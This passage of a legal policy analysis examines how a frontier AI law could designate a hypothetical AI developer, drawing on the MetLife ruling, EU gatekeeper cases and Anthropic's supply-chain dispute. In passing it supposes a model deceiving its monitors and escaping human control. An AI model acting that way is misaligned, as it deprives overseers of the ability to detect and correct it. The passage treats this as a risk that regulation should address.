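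MetLife complained that FSOC had ignored $48.7 billion of collateral, assets that creditors could seize if MetLife did not pay. FSOC answered that creditors would sell whatever they seized, which could push down prices and hurt other firms. That is a reasonable concern, but FSOC did not estimate this effect either, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

The judge thought FSOC's method might have suited a designation based on MetLife's activities, but FSOC had not used that ground. To designate MetLife based on its potential distress, FSOC needed to trace how that distress would cause the damage.

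### The cost of designation

MetLife said designation would cost billions of dollars, and FSOC had deliberately left costs out of its analysis. Dodd-Frank requires cost-benefit analysis for some other decisions but does not mention it for designations. FSOC also argued that only the Federal Reserve's standards would impose costs, and the Federal Reserve had not yet written any for MetLife.

Collyer relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The law in that case let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate power plants when this was "appropriate and necessary". The agency had decided to regulate without considering the cost, which it estimated at $9.6 billion a year. The court held that the agency had to consider cost when deciding whether regulation was appropriate.

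Dodd-Frank also contains the word "appropriate", but only in a clause that lets FSOC consider other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate. Collyer therefore had to find that cost was related to risk. She did so by accepting an argument FSOC had never answered, that billions of dollars in new costs could make MetLife more vulnerable to distress. She also rejected waiting to consider costs until the Federal Reserve wrote its standards, because FSOC had already decided to regulate.

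### Criticism of the ruling

Simpson Thacher (2016), a law firm, called the court's grounds largely procedural but thought the case showed how hard it is for regulators to define systemic risk in clear empirical terms. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew, who chaired FSOC, complained that the court had imposed requirements that Congress never enacted. The *Brief of Professors of Law and Finance as Amici Curiae Supporting Defendant* (2015) had already supported FSOC. Daniel Schwarcz, who later wrote the article on regulating entities and activities with Kress and McCoy, was among the professors who filed briefs in the appeal (MetLife's *Brief for Appellee*, 2016).

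The vulnerability holding is the easiest part of the ruling to defend. Collyer held FSOC to its own guidance, which was quite clear, and FSOC could have avoided the problem by openly amending that guidance before it voted. Critics can point out that the statutory test is whether a company's distress "could pose a threat", so Congress seems to have assumed the distress and left FSOC to assess only its consequences. But Collyer did not hold that the statute requires FSOC to estimate the likelihood of distress.

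Her demand for estimated losses is more debatable. FSOC argued that MetLife's approach would set "an unduly high and falsely precise threshold". Panics often do more damage than the losses that start them. In September 2008 a money market fund with about $62 billion in assets wrote off $785 million of Lehman Brothers debt, little more than 1% of its assets. Investors then pulled hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds. An estimate of direct losses would have missed nearly all of the danger. Still, FSOC could have used that episode to estimate how investors might react to MetLife's distress, and a rough range with an explanation would probably have satisfied the court.

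The ruling on costs is the weakest part of the court's opinion. In *Michigan v. EPA*, "appropriate" described the decision to regulate, whereas in Dodd-Frank it describes only which additional risk factors FSOC may consider. The link between cost and distress is also doubtful, because the usual costs of supervision, such as holding more capital, make a firm less likely to fail. FSOC would have had a stronger case if it had made that point in its decision.

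### The appeal

The government appealed in April 2016, and the federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments that October. While the appeal was pending, Donald Trump became president, and in April 2017 he ordered the Treasury to review the designation process. The Treasury's report that November recommended most of the changes MetLife had wanted. In January 2018 FSOC and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did. The appeals court's only opinion in the case, issued in 2017, was about public access to sealed court papers.

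Collyer's opinion therefore stands, but no higher court has endorsed it, and it does not bind other district judges. FSOC's review, the lawsuit and the appeal took four and a half years, and in that time an administration that no longer wanted the designation replaced the one that had defended it. A well-funded developer could expect the same if its case ran past an election.

### Three versions of the guidance

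FSOC rewrote its guidance in December 2019. It would first look for risky activities across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them, and would consider designating a firm only if that failed. Before designating a firm, it would weigh the costs against the benefits and, if the case rested on the firm's possible distress, assess how likely that distress was. It also raised the level of economic damage that counted as a threat from "significant" to "severe".

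Under a new administration, FSOC reversed most of this in November 2023. Its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) gave a reason for dropping each requirement. Waiting for other regulators to act could delay FSOC's response to a threat. FSOC considered financial crises too unpredictable for a useful cost-benefit analysis, and Congress had not asked for one. An official estimate that a company was likely to fail could frighten its creditors into withdrawing their money, causing the failure FSOC wanted to prevent. Some commenters argued that the MetLife ruling made the cost and likelihood analyses compulsory, but FSOC was not persuaded (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023).

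FSOC probably met Collyer's first objection by acknowledging its reversal and giving reasons for it. But her ruling on costs rested on the statute and *Michigan v. EPA*, so a company designated under the 2023 guidance without any cost analysis could still cite her opinion.

In March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose a return to most of the 2019 approach. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) would bring back the activities-first process, the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of likelihood, though FSOC would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would also add what lawyers call an off-ramp. After a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to address material risks within 180 days.

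| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work | No fixed order | Activities first | No fixed order | Activities first |
| Likelihood of distress | Disputed in court | Assessed | Not assessed | Assessed |
| Costs and benefits | Not compared | Compared | Not compared | Compared |
| What counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |
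| Chance to fix the problem | Company learned of the review only at the third stage | Early notice, so the company could act | Early notice, but FSOC would not wait | FSOC identifies steps, normally with 180 days to act |

An off-ramp could have suited GE Capital better than a life insurer, although GE Capital's sales took much longer than 180 days. FSOC concedes in the notice that its new procedure could delay action that a designation would achieve more effectively. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, which two other campaign groups joined, opposed the proposal because it would make dangerous firms harder to designate. The new process would not limit FSOC's separate power to act in an emergency.

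FSOC has not finished the new guidance. It was still working on a final version after its 15 July meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reported that the members voted on a budget and the July minutes on 29 September. Until FSOC adopts a final text, the 2023 guidance remains in force. H.R. 3682, a bill introduced in the House in June 2025, would require FSOC to consider alternatives before designating a company, including changes the company offers to make. If the bill became law, FSOC could not later remove that requirement by rewriting its guidance.

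In 2019 FSOC committed to seeking public comment before amending the guidance, which made quick changes harder. The 2023 revision took more than six months from proposal to adoption. An AI authority could make a similar commitment, which would give developers some warning of changes but slow the authority's response when models improved quickly.

### The likelihood of a catastrophe

Suppose Congress copied FSOC's power and let an authority designate any developer whose model "could pose a threat" of catastrophe. Would the authority have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was before designating Northfield Research?

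Collyer's opinion would not require the authority to assess likelihood if neither the statute nor the authority's own guidance did. "Could" is a low standard, and the authority could adopt guidance that openly limited its analysis to what would happen if somebody misused the model or it escaped human control. It would need to word that guidance carefully. If it listed weak security as a sign that thieves were "more likely" to steal the model's weights, it would commit itself to considering likelihood, as FSOC did.

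A duty to weigh costs would make likelihood relevant again, because the value of preventing a disaster depends on its probability. FSOC's 2026 proposal suggests measuring the likelihood of distress with data such as "distance to default", which compares the value of a company's assets with its debts. Researchers have tested such measures on many past failures of financial firms, but an AI authority has no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

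It could instead work out how much supervision would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Suppose supervising Northfield Research cost $20 million a year and a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage:

$20 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

Supervision would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 5,000. If the weights had a 2% chance of being stolen each year, and one theft in 50 led to catastrophe, the yearly risk from theft would be 1 in 2,500. Supervision that halved the chance of theft would then just meet the threshold. The authority would still have to defend each figure, but a judge can assess an estimate of how often thieves succeed more easily than a single number for the probability of disaster. US agencies have used this kind of break-even analysis for rules against terrorism, where attacks are also rare and hard to predict.

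To support such figures, government testers and the developer could measure what the model can do, for instance whether it helps untrained people plan a biological attack. Security specialists could try to break into Northfield Cloud's servers. California already collects reports of critical safety incidents, which can show how often safeguards fail, even though most will describe minor harm. This evidence would not prove the probability of a catastrophe, but an agency does not need proof to survive arbitrary and capricious review.

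Publishing the estimate might do some harm, as FSOC feared in 2023. A laboratory's customers might leave, but the greater danger is that thieves would learn where to look from an official report on its weak security. An AI authority could publish a summary and give the details only to the developer and the court, although outsiders would then be less able to check the authority's reasoning.

### The damage and the remedy

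An authority would also have to explain how a dangerous ability leads to harm. Reporting that Northfield's model scored very high on a biology test and had ten million users would resemble FSOC's list of MetLife's exposures. To support a designation, the authority would need to say who might misuse the model, which obstacles the model would remove for them, and why other models or a search engine would not help them as much.

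A model's safeguards resemble MetLife's collateral. Northfield Research would argue that its model refuses dangerous requests and that the authority had tested a version without those refusals. The European Commission already rejects good safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from its heavier duties. An American authority could take the same position, but it would have to explain why, for example by showing that someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

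An authority could reduce its burden by relying on a ground like Dodd-Frank's second, which concerns a company's activities. Collyer suggested that FSOC's analysis of connections between firms would fit that ground, but FSOC has never used it, so no court has tested what it requires. The authority would still have to explain why the activity could do serious harm.

If Congress put the duties in the statute, costs would be easier to estimate for AI than they were for MetLife, because Northfield could work out what an audit, a security programme and a safety framework would cost. Congress could also state whether the authority must consider costs, so that courts would not have to infer the answer from the word "appropriate".

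An off-ramp would work for some risks. If Northfield improved its security within 180 days, the authority might have no further reason to designate it. But Northfield trained its model in only 94 days, which would leave 86 days to put the weights online for anyone to download. An AI authority should therefore be able to freeze a release while a developer uses the off-ramp, or at least impose interim duties.

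### Fixed thresholds

A threshold written into the statute avoids most of these problems. If Congress places duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, no agency has to decide that a particular company is dangerous, so there is no designation to challenge as arbitrary. Congress also does not have to explain its choice. A company could still claim that the threshold was unconstitutional, but courts usually uphold economic legislation if they can think of any rational basis for it, and the fact that larger models tend to be more capable would be enough.

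The company could still dispute whether it met the threshold. Northfield Research might argue that its chips ran at lower utilisation than the agency assumed, or that Northfield Cloud had used half of the computing power. These questions are narrower than whether a company threatens the country, and better records or a clearer definition would settle most of them.

The MetLife problem would return, however, when an agency changed the threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, ties its thresholds to catastrophic risk. If the Under Secretary of Commerce raised the spending threshold from $1 billion to $2 billion, somebody could sue, arguing that the Commerce Department had no evidence that a laboratory spending $1.5 billion was safe. Congress could prevent this by writing a formula into the statute, such as one that raises the threshold in line with a published index of chip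 prices, but a formula would respond badly to unforeseen changes.

By 2023, FSOC thought the uniform thresholds in its old first stage were a poor fit for such varied firms and would probably become obsolete as the firms' business changed. If a law combined a fixed threshold with designation, as the EU's does, the authority would have to defend only a few designations and could spend more time on the evidence for each.

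### Courts after *Loper Bright*

When FSOC defended its refusal to consider costs, it asked Collyer to defer to its reading of Dodd-Frank. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can give weight to the agency's view if they find it persuasive.

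The new rule would probably not have changed the MetLife result, because FSOC lost even with *Chevron* available. It would matter more in a lawsuit over the next designation. Dodd-Frank does not define "threat to the financial stability of the United States", and FSOC has changed its interpretation in each new version of its guidance. Courts tend to give more weight to interpretations an agency has held consistently, so they are unlikely to give much weight to FSOC's latest one.

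Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy under the arbitrary and capricious standard, so an agency with good test results should fare well on a factual question such as whether a model can help make a weapon. But whether Northfield Cloud is a "frontier developer" is mainly a question of what a statute means. Suppose a federal law copied California's definition, and the Commerce Department issued a rule saying that a company has "initiated" training if it pays for a sister company to do it. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted that as one reasonable reading of a vague word. Now a judge would look for the best reading, and might well conclude that paying for training is different from starting it.

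Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term. The *Loper Bright* court accepted that some statutes do this, and that a judge should then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A federal AI law could authorise the Under Secretary to define "frontier developer" by rule, "including the circumstances in which affiliated companies are a single developer". Companies could still challenge the rule as arbitrary, but the department would not have to persuade a judge that its definition was the only correct one.

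*Loper Bright* rests on the federal law on agency procedure, so it does not bind state courts applying SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. California's courts already decide case by case how much weight an agency's reading of a statute deserves. Northfield Cloud could therefore be a developer under a state law but not under a federal law with the same wording. Legislators who want the sister company covered would do better to say so in the definition.

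## Later court cases on designation

MetLife won because FSOC relied on a prediction about a crisis and explained it badly. Under two European Union laws, the European Commission designates large online companies mainly by their number of users and financial size, and several of those companies have challenged their designations in court. In the United States, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk in 2026 under statutes that contain no thresholds, and Anthropic sued twice.

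### Designation by numbers in the EU

Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if it has a significant impact on the EU market, has an entrenched position there, and provides a "core platform service" that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers, such as an app store, search engine or social network. Gatekeepers must follow rules such as not ranking their own products above those of rivals.

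The DMA presumes that a company meets these conditions if its figures are high enough. The General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, summarised the thresholds in a case about TikTok's owner, *Bytedance v Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2024):

- For impact, the company has EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
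- For the gateway condition, the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- For an entrenched position, the service has met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

A company above the thresholds must notify the Commission and can argue that, exceptionally, it should not be a gatekeeper. The Commission can reject those arguments without a full investigation unless they "manifestly" call the presumptions into question. This makes the procedure quick. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and was designated 64 days later. FSOC's review of MetLife took about eight times as long.

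Each decision names a company and then lists its services. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the Commission designated "Meta", meaning Meta Platforms, Inc. and every company it controls, and listed Facebook, Messenger, Marketplace and other services. Most of a gatekeeper's duties concern the listed services. An AI authority could similarly name the Northfield group and list its frontier model, without deciding whether Northfield Research or Northfield Cloud was the developer.

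The Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals mainly with illegal and harmful content, has a simpler test. A "very large online platform" has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Its provider must assess the platform's risks to society and pay for yearly independent audits. The DSA has no revenue test, and a provider above the threshold cannot avoid designation by arguing that its platform is harmless.

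### ByteDance and the value of a whole group

ByteDance's EU revenue was below €7.5 billion in all three years, so the Commission relied on its market value, which was well above €75 billion. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the number required. ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds but argued that its market value came mainly from China and showed little about its position in Europe. Its Asian businesses weren't available in the EU, and TikTok's European revenue was less than 5% of the group's total.

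In July 2024 the General Court rejected ByteDance's objection to counting the value of its business in China. The DMA refers to a company's global value, regardless of where it comes from. The court also accepted the Commission's reasoning that a group-wide figure measures financial capacity, since ByteDance could use money from China to strengthen TikTok in Europe or to buy a European competitor. If cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, ByteDance had to prove it, and TikTok's rapid growth in Europe suggested otherwise.

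The same reasoning supports counting revenue from Northfield's shops in a law's size test for its laboratory, because the shops' profits can pay for chips. It would not support a test based on group revenue alone. The DMA's value threshold matters only for a company that also has a service with 45 million users, so it cannot make a rich group with no important platform a gatekeeper. In a frontier AI law, the compute threshold similarly excludes rich groups that do not train large models.

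The Commission made a legal mistake by dismissing ByteDance's low European revenue as irrelevant on the ground that the revenue and value thresholds are alternatives. The court held that low revenue could form part of a wider argument against designation, but that the mistake had not affected the outcome because ByteDance's other arguments had failed.

The court also held that a company's arguments must call the presumptions into question "with a high degree of plausibility". ByteDance had argued that raising doubts should be enough to force a full investigation.

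ByteDance appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. Its lawyers argued that the Commission was using a law meant for entrenched companies against fast-growing challengers, according to Courthouse News. The Commission replied that the law was meant to reach such companies before it was too late. On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, whose advice does not bind the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026) notes in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the court had asked Biondi to address only part of the case. The opinion concentrates on the standard of proof and on whether TikTok is an important gateway, so it seems to leave the argument about Chinese value to the judges, who have not yet ruled.

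Biondi would make the Commission open an investigation whenever a company's arguments are compelling enough, although the DMA says only that it "may". But Biondi would require a company to submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel objects that this evidence requirement is much harsher than ordinary competition law, under which the authority carries the burden of proof and a company can bring new evidence to court.

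The outcome matters for AI because a provider that contests the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk must also offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The AI Act leaves out "manifestly", so a court might require slightly less. If the rule about early evidence carried over, it would create a problem for Northfield, which would have only forecasts of its model's capabilities when it notified the Commission.

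### Splitting a service and merging it

Article 13 of the DMA forbids a company to divide a service, by contract, technology or any other means, in order to stay below the user thresholds. If a company split a marketplace with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each for that reason, the Commission could still designate it. Moving one of the apps to a sister company would not prevent this, because the DMA treats all companies under common control as one undertaking.

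The rule on common control applies whatever the company's motive, whereas Article 13 applies only if the company meant to avoid the thresholds. A frontier AI law would benefit from both, because a ban on deliberate splitting alone would not cover Northfield.

The leading cases have addressed an earlier question, which is what counts as one service. The Commission treated the versions of Apple's App Store for different devices as one service. The General Court agreed in July 2026 because every version connects app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission did not have to show that Apple had separated the versions to avoid the law.

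Meta told the Commission that Facebook, Messenger, Marketplace and several other services were all one social network. The General Court held that Messenger is a separate service, mainly because most of its users reach it through its own phone app. The Commission could also count people who used both Messenger and Facebook as users of each, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on the judgment.

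An AI company will have similar reasons to argue about where one model ends and another begins. If several smaller models work together as one product, their developer would want each counted separately toward a compute threshold. But if a law required a risk assessment for each model, the developer might describe them as a single model.

Meta did win on Marketplace, Facebook's section for buying and selling goods. On 31 July 2023, four weeks after notifying the Commission, Meta limited the number of listings each user could publish. This removed the criterion the Commission had been using to identify business users. The Commission still relied on data from the previous three years and designated Marketplace in September.

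The General Court annulled that part of the decision in June 2026. It held that the Commission should have considered the facts as they stood on the day of its decision, including the new limit, and had not explained why Marketplace still connected businesses with consumers. High user figures could not make up for these errors, because the presumptions apply only to a service the Commission has correctly classified. A compute threshold has the same limitation, because proving that Northfield's model took 2 × 10^26 operations does not prove that Northfield Cloud trained it.

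By then the Commission had already repealed Marketplace's designation, in April 2025, after further changes by Meta took the number of business users below 10,000. The court ruled anyway because an annulment, unlike a repeal, also removes the designation for the past. Meta had been required to comply for more than 13 months and might want to claim damages.

### Zalando's mixed shop

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets outside sellers offer goods through its Partner Programme. In September 2025, the EU's General Court upheld Zalando's designation under the DSA. The court held that Zalando's website was an online platform only in relation to the outside sellers, because the DSA's rules for platforms don't apply to a shop's sales of its own goods.

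Zalando reported about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million of them counted, based on the Partner Programme's share of sales by value. The court rejected this method because the DSA counts people who see outside sellers' information, whether or not they buy anything. A customer who buys a coat from Zalando itself may have looked at other sellers' coats first.

Zalando's website showed its own products alongside those of outside sellers, Courthouse News reported, and the company could not tell which users had seen the outside sellers' offers. The Commission could therefore treat all users as having seen those offers, according to Euronews (2025). To fall below the threshold of 45 million users, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of its monthly users had not seen them.

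Zalando lost, in effect, because it could not separate its two businesses. The judgment gives some support to presuming that all of a conglomerate's spending on AI chips went on AI development unless the group shows otherwise. But the DSA already required Zalando to publish its user numbers, so a frontier AI law that used such a presumption should specify in advance which records groups must keep.

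Zalando complained to heise online (*Classification as VLOP*) that the law was applied inconsistently because there was no common method for counting users, and said it would appeal. The complaint is fair, because the Commission had not used its power under the DSA to set a method when it designated Zalando, and a company near the threshold could reasonably have reached a different total from the Commission's.

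Amazon argued instead that the 45 million threshold was itself unlawful, partly because online shops do not create the kinds of systemic risk that social networks do. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025, holding that legislators had not clearly erred in treating very large marketplaces as a possible source of such risks. *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025) also records that the Commission had designated the "Amazon Store" and that the company that sued was the legal successor to another Amazon subsidiary. Because the designation named the service, it was easy to see what the decision still covered after the change of company.

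### Anthropic and the "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

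The Pentagon used two statutes, both meant to keep compromised suppliers out of government systems. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. 41 U.S.C. § 4713, enacted in 2018, covers the same kind of risk from "any person". Neither sets a threshold for the supplier's size or for what its products can do. Companies must challenge a decision under Section 4713 directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one in a federal district court in California.

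Anthropic claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its views, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it due process. It also argued that the decisions were arbitrary and went beyond what the statutes allow.

The California judge blocked the Section 3252 label temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The judge found that the government had violated both amendments and the law on agency procedure, and did not believe it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national defence days before the label, and the department was still trying to agree a contract with the company immediately after it.

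The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September. By two votes to one, it held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by Section 4713, and it found no constitutional violation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

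The two courts may have disagreed partly because the statutes use different terms, and "any person" is easier to satisfy than "adversary". But they also disagreed about the Constitution, which the difference in wording cannot explain.

Unlike a SIFI designation, the label did not require Anthropic to write a safety plan or submit to audits. It determined what the Pentagon could buy and use, and governments have much more freedom to choose their suppliers than to regulate companies. The Pentagon also objected to Anthropic's limits on its model, whereas a systemic-risk designation would normally encourage such limits. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is therefore weak evidence of whether a court would let a safety regulator designate a developer because its model could cause a catastrophe.

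The Anthropic case suggests that courts will more readily accept a broad judgement about a named AI company when the government presents it as a matter of national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label on Anthropic while it considered the case. It weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth up to billions of dollars. MetLife also claimed costs in the billions, and the judge in its case held that FSOC had to consider them.

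The dispute also showed how a decision about one AI company can affect larger groups. When Hegseth announced the label on 27 February, he said no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google do business with the military and rent computing to Anthropic, so the order, read literally, would have cut off much of the computing Claude depends on. The California judge struck down the order. A conglomerate that trains its models in its own data centres would be less exposed to such an order, though it might have more government contracts to lose.

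### The results compared with MetLife's

| Decision | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MetLife, 2014 | Judgement about possible distress | Overturned; appeal dropped |
| ByteDance, 2023 | Numerical presumptions | Upheld; appeal pending |
| Zalando, 2023 | Number of users | Upheld; Zalando said it would appeal |
| Amazon Store, 2023 | Number of users | Upheld |
| Apple's App Store, 2023 | Numerical presumptions | Upheld |
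| Meta's Messenger, 2023 | Numerical presumptions | Upheld |
| Meta's Marketplace, 2023 | Numerical presumptions | Annulled |
| Anthropic, Section 3252 | Judgement about security risk | Overturned |
| Anthropic, Section 4713 | Judgement about security risk | Upheld; rehearing request pending |

Courts upheld five of the six decisions based on numbers, but only one of the three that relied on open-ended judgement. The sample is small and includes only companies that sued, and one court decided all six of the European cases.

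The most likely explanation for the difference is what each authority had to prove. The Commission had to show that TikTok already had 45 million users, which was undisputed, whereas FSOC had to show how a near-collapse of MetLife would affect other firms, which nobody could observe. Training compute is more like a user count, although developers have to estimate it, while the chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon is more like FSOC's prediction.

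An authority that relies on numbers must still explain its decision. The Commission lost on Marketplace, much as FSOC lost to MetLife, because it did not connect the facts to its conclusion. European and American judges both ask whether an authority gave adequate reasons, and they do not necessarily overturn a decision over a minor error.

Several differences between the legal systems limit the comparison. Under the DMA, the company must rebut the presumptions, while under Dodd-Frank, FSOC had to justify each designation. A gatekeeper must comply within six months with rules already written into the DMA, and a judge refused to suspend ByteDance's designation while it sued. MetLife's designation placed it under Federal Reserve supervision, but the Fed never finished the standards that would apply. Politics also played a part. The Commission that took office in December 2024 kept defending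 its predecessor's decisions, whereas a new US administration dropped the MetLife appeal.

FSOC also used numerical thresholds, but only to choose which companies to examine, so it still had to justify each designation in full. Congress could instead cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer proves that the model is not dangerous. An American court would then start with the developer's evidence, as the General Court did in ByteDance's case.

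## How far the duties reach inside the group

The European Commission's gatekeeper decision on Meta named the whole group but tied most of the duties to a short list of services. Once a frontier AI law covers Northfield, legislators have to settle how far its duties reach. They could put them on:

- Northfield Research alone, because it trained the model
- Northfield Research and the parent company, which controls its budget
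- every company in the group, including the shops and the insurer
- a new company that Northfield must set up to hold its AI business

SB 53's duties bind only the developer. But Northfield Research does not control everything its safety plan depends on, because Northfield Cloud owns the chips and stores the weights. If the whole group uses one system of staff accounts, a thief with a shop manager's password has already taken a first step toward stealing the model. In 2013, thieves reached the payment systems of the US retailer Target after stealing a login from a refrigeration contractor.

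Sister companies may also use a model long before the public can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. It also cites a 2026 estimate by the research group METR that the best models inside the laboratories were about two months ahead of the best public ones. At Northfield, the insurance and logistics units could be running a model that no outsider has seen.

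### Use by sister companies under SB 53

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model in California. Deploying a model means making it available to a "third party", a term SB 53 does not define. If Northfield's insurer is a third party, Northfield Research must publish the report before the insurer first uses the model to handle a claim. The report would have to describe the model's intended uses and summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk.

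If the insurer is not a third party, its use is presumably internal, and different duties apply. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it reviews the risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages any catastrophic risk from that use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public would learn less than from a transparency report.

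Northfield's lawyers might try to avoid both sets of duties by arguing that the insurer is a separate legal person, so its use is not internal, and that it belongs to the same group, so it is not a third party. A court would probably not accept both arguments. The legislature defined "affiliate" and used the word to combine companies' revenue, which suggests that it would have said so if it had meant to treat affiliates as one company here too. That favours treating the insurer as a third party, although commercial contracts often exclude affiliates from the meaning of that term. Northfield Cloud is easier to classify, because giving someone a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it is not deployment.

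The reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The insurer has no duty to report. If its staff noticed the model deceiving the people who monitor it and told only their own managers, Northfield Research could say it had not discovered an incident.

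SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers to the authorities. But it bans only the frontier developer from retaliating, so a security engineer at Northfield Cloud who guards the weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Use by sister companies under the AI Act

In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market. That includes supplying it for use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The definition has no exception for companies with the same owner. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, describes supply as an offer or agreement between two or more legal or natural persons. Northfield Research and an insurance subsidiary in Dublin are separate legal persons, so an agreement between them could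 count as supply.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer places its model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU to a "downstream actor", meaning a company that builds the model into a system. If the Commission treated sister companies as one actor, it would turn to recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service.

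The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Claims handling in Dublin does not qualify, but a tool that summarises meetings at Northfield's Lisbon office would meet both conditions. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a note for US developers by the law firm Weil, treats these two conditions as sufficient and therefore places purely internal use generally outside the Act.

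Northfield probably could not rely on the exception even for the Lisbon tool. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also limits the exception to models without systemic risk. The recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports this, because it singles out models with systemic risk for their potentially significant negative effects. Northfield's model is far above the compute threshold at which the Act presumes such risk. However, the Commission's later guidelines mention only the conditions about essential services and people's rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so Northfield could still argue that the exception applies.

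Safety researchers worry most about using a model to build its successor, but this use is harder to bring under the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, argues that the phrase "putting into service" brings in-house use within the Act. But Pistillo points out that Article 2 applies this phrase to AI systems, not models.

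Pistillo's own argument relies on recital 97. A model needs tools, permissions and access to data before it can do much research, and adding them turns it into an AI system. Once the developer puts that system into service for its own use, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo considers it an open question whether an exception for systems built solely for scientific research would still apply, and a company with good legal advice could probably delay an answer for years.

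Legislators could settle the matter for affiliates by defining internal use to include use by any company in the group. The insurer's use would then need a risk assessment but not a public report. Anthropic's framework comes close to this arrangement. Under it, a developer would publish a full system card when it released a model for general access, and its six-monthly risk reports would also cover any substantially riskier models it used internally. But the framework does not define internal use either.

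### Binding the parent or the whole group

Northfield Research may not have the money to pay a fine. Suppose the parent owns the weights and funds Northfield Research month by month, so that the subsidiary never holds more than $10 million. A $50 million fine would bankrupt the subsidiary, but the parent would lose at most $10 million, hire the researchers into another subsidiary and continue the work. The parent may not have set up its funding this way to avoid fines, since many groups keep cash in one central account.

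A law could require the developer to hold a minimum amount of capital or carry insurance. Making the parent guarantee the developer's fines would be simpler, and it would cost the group nothing if it complied with the law.

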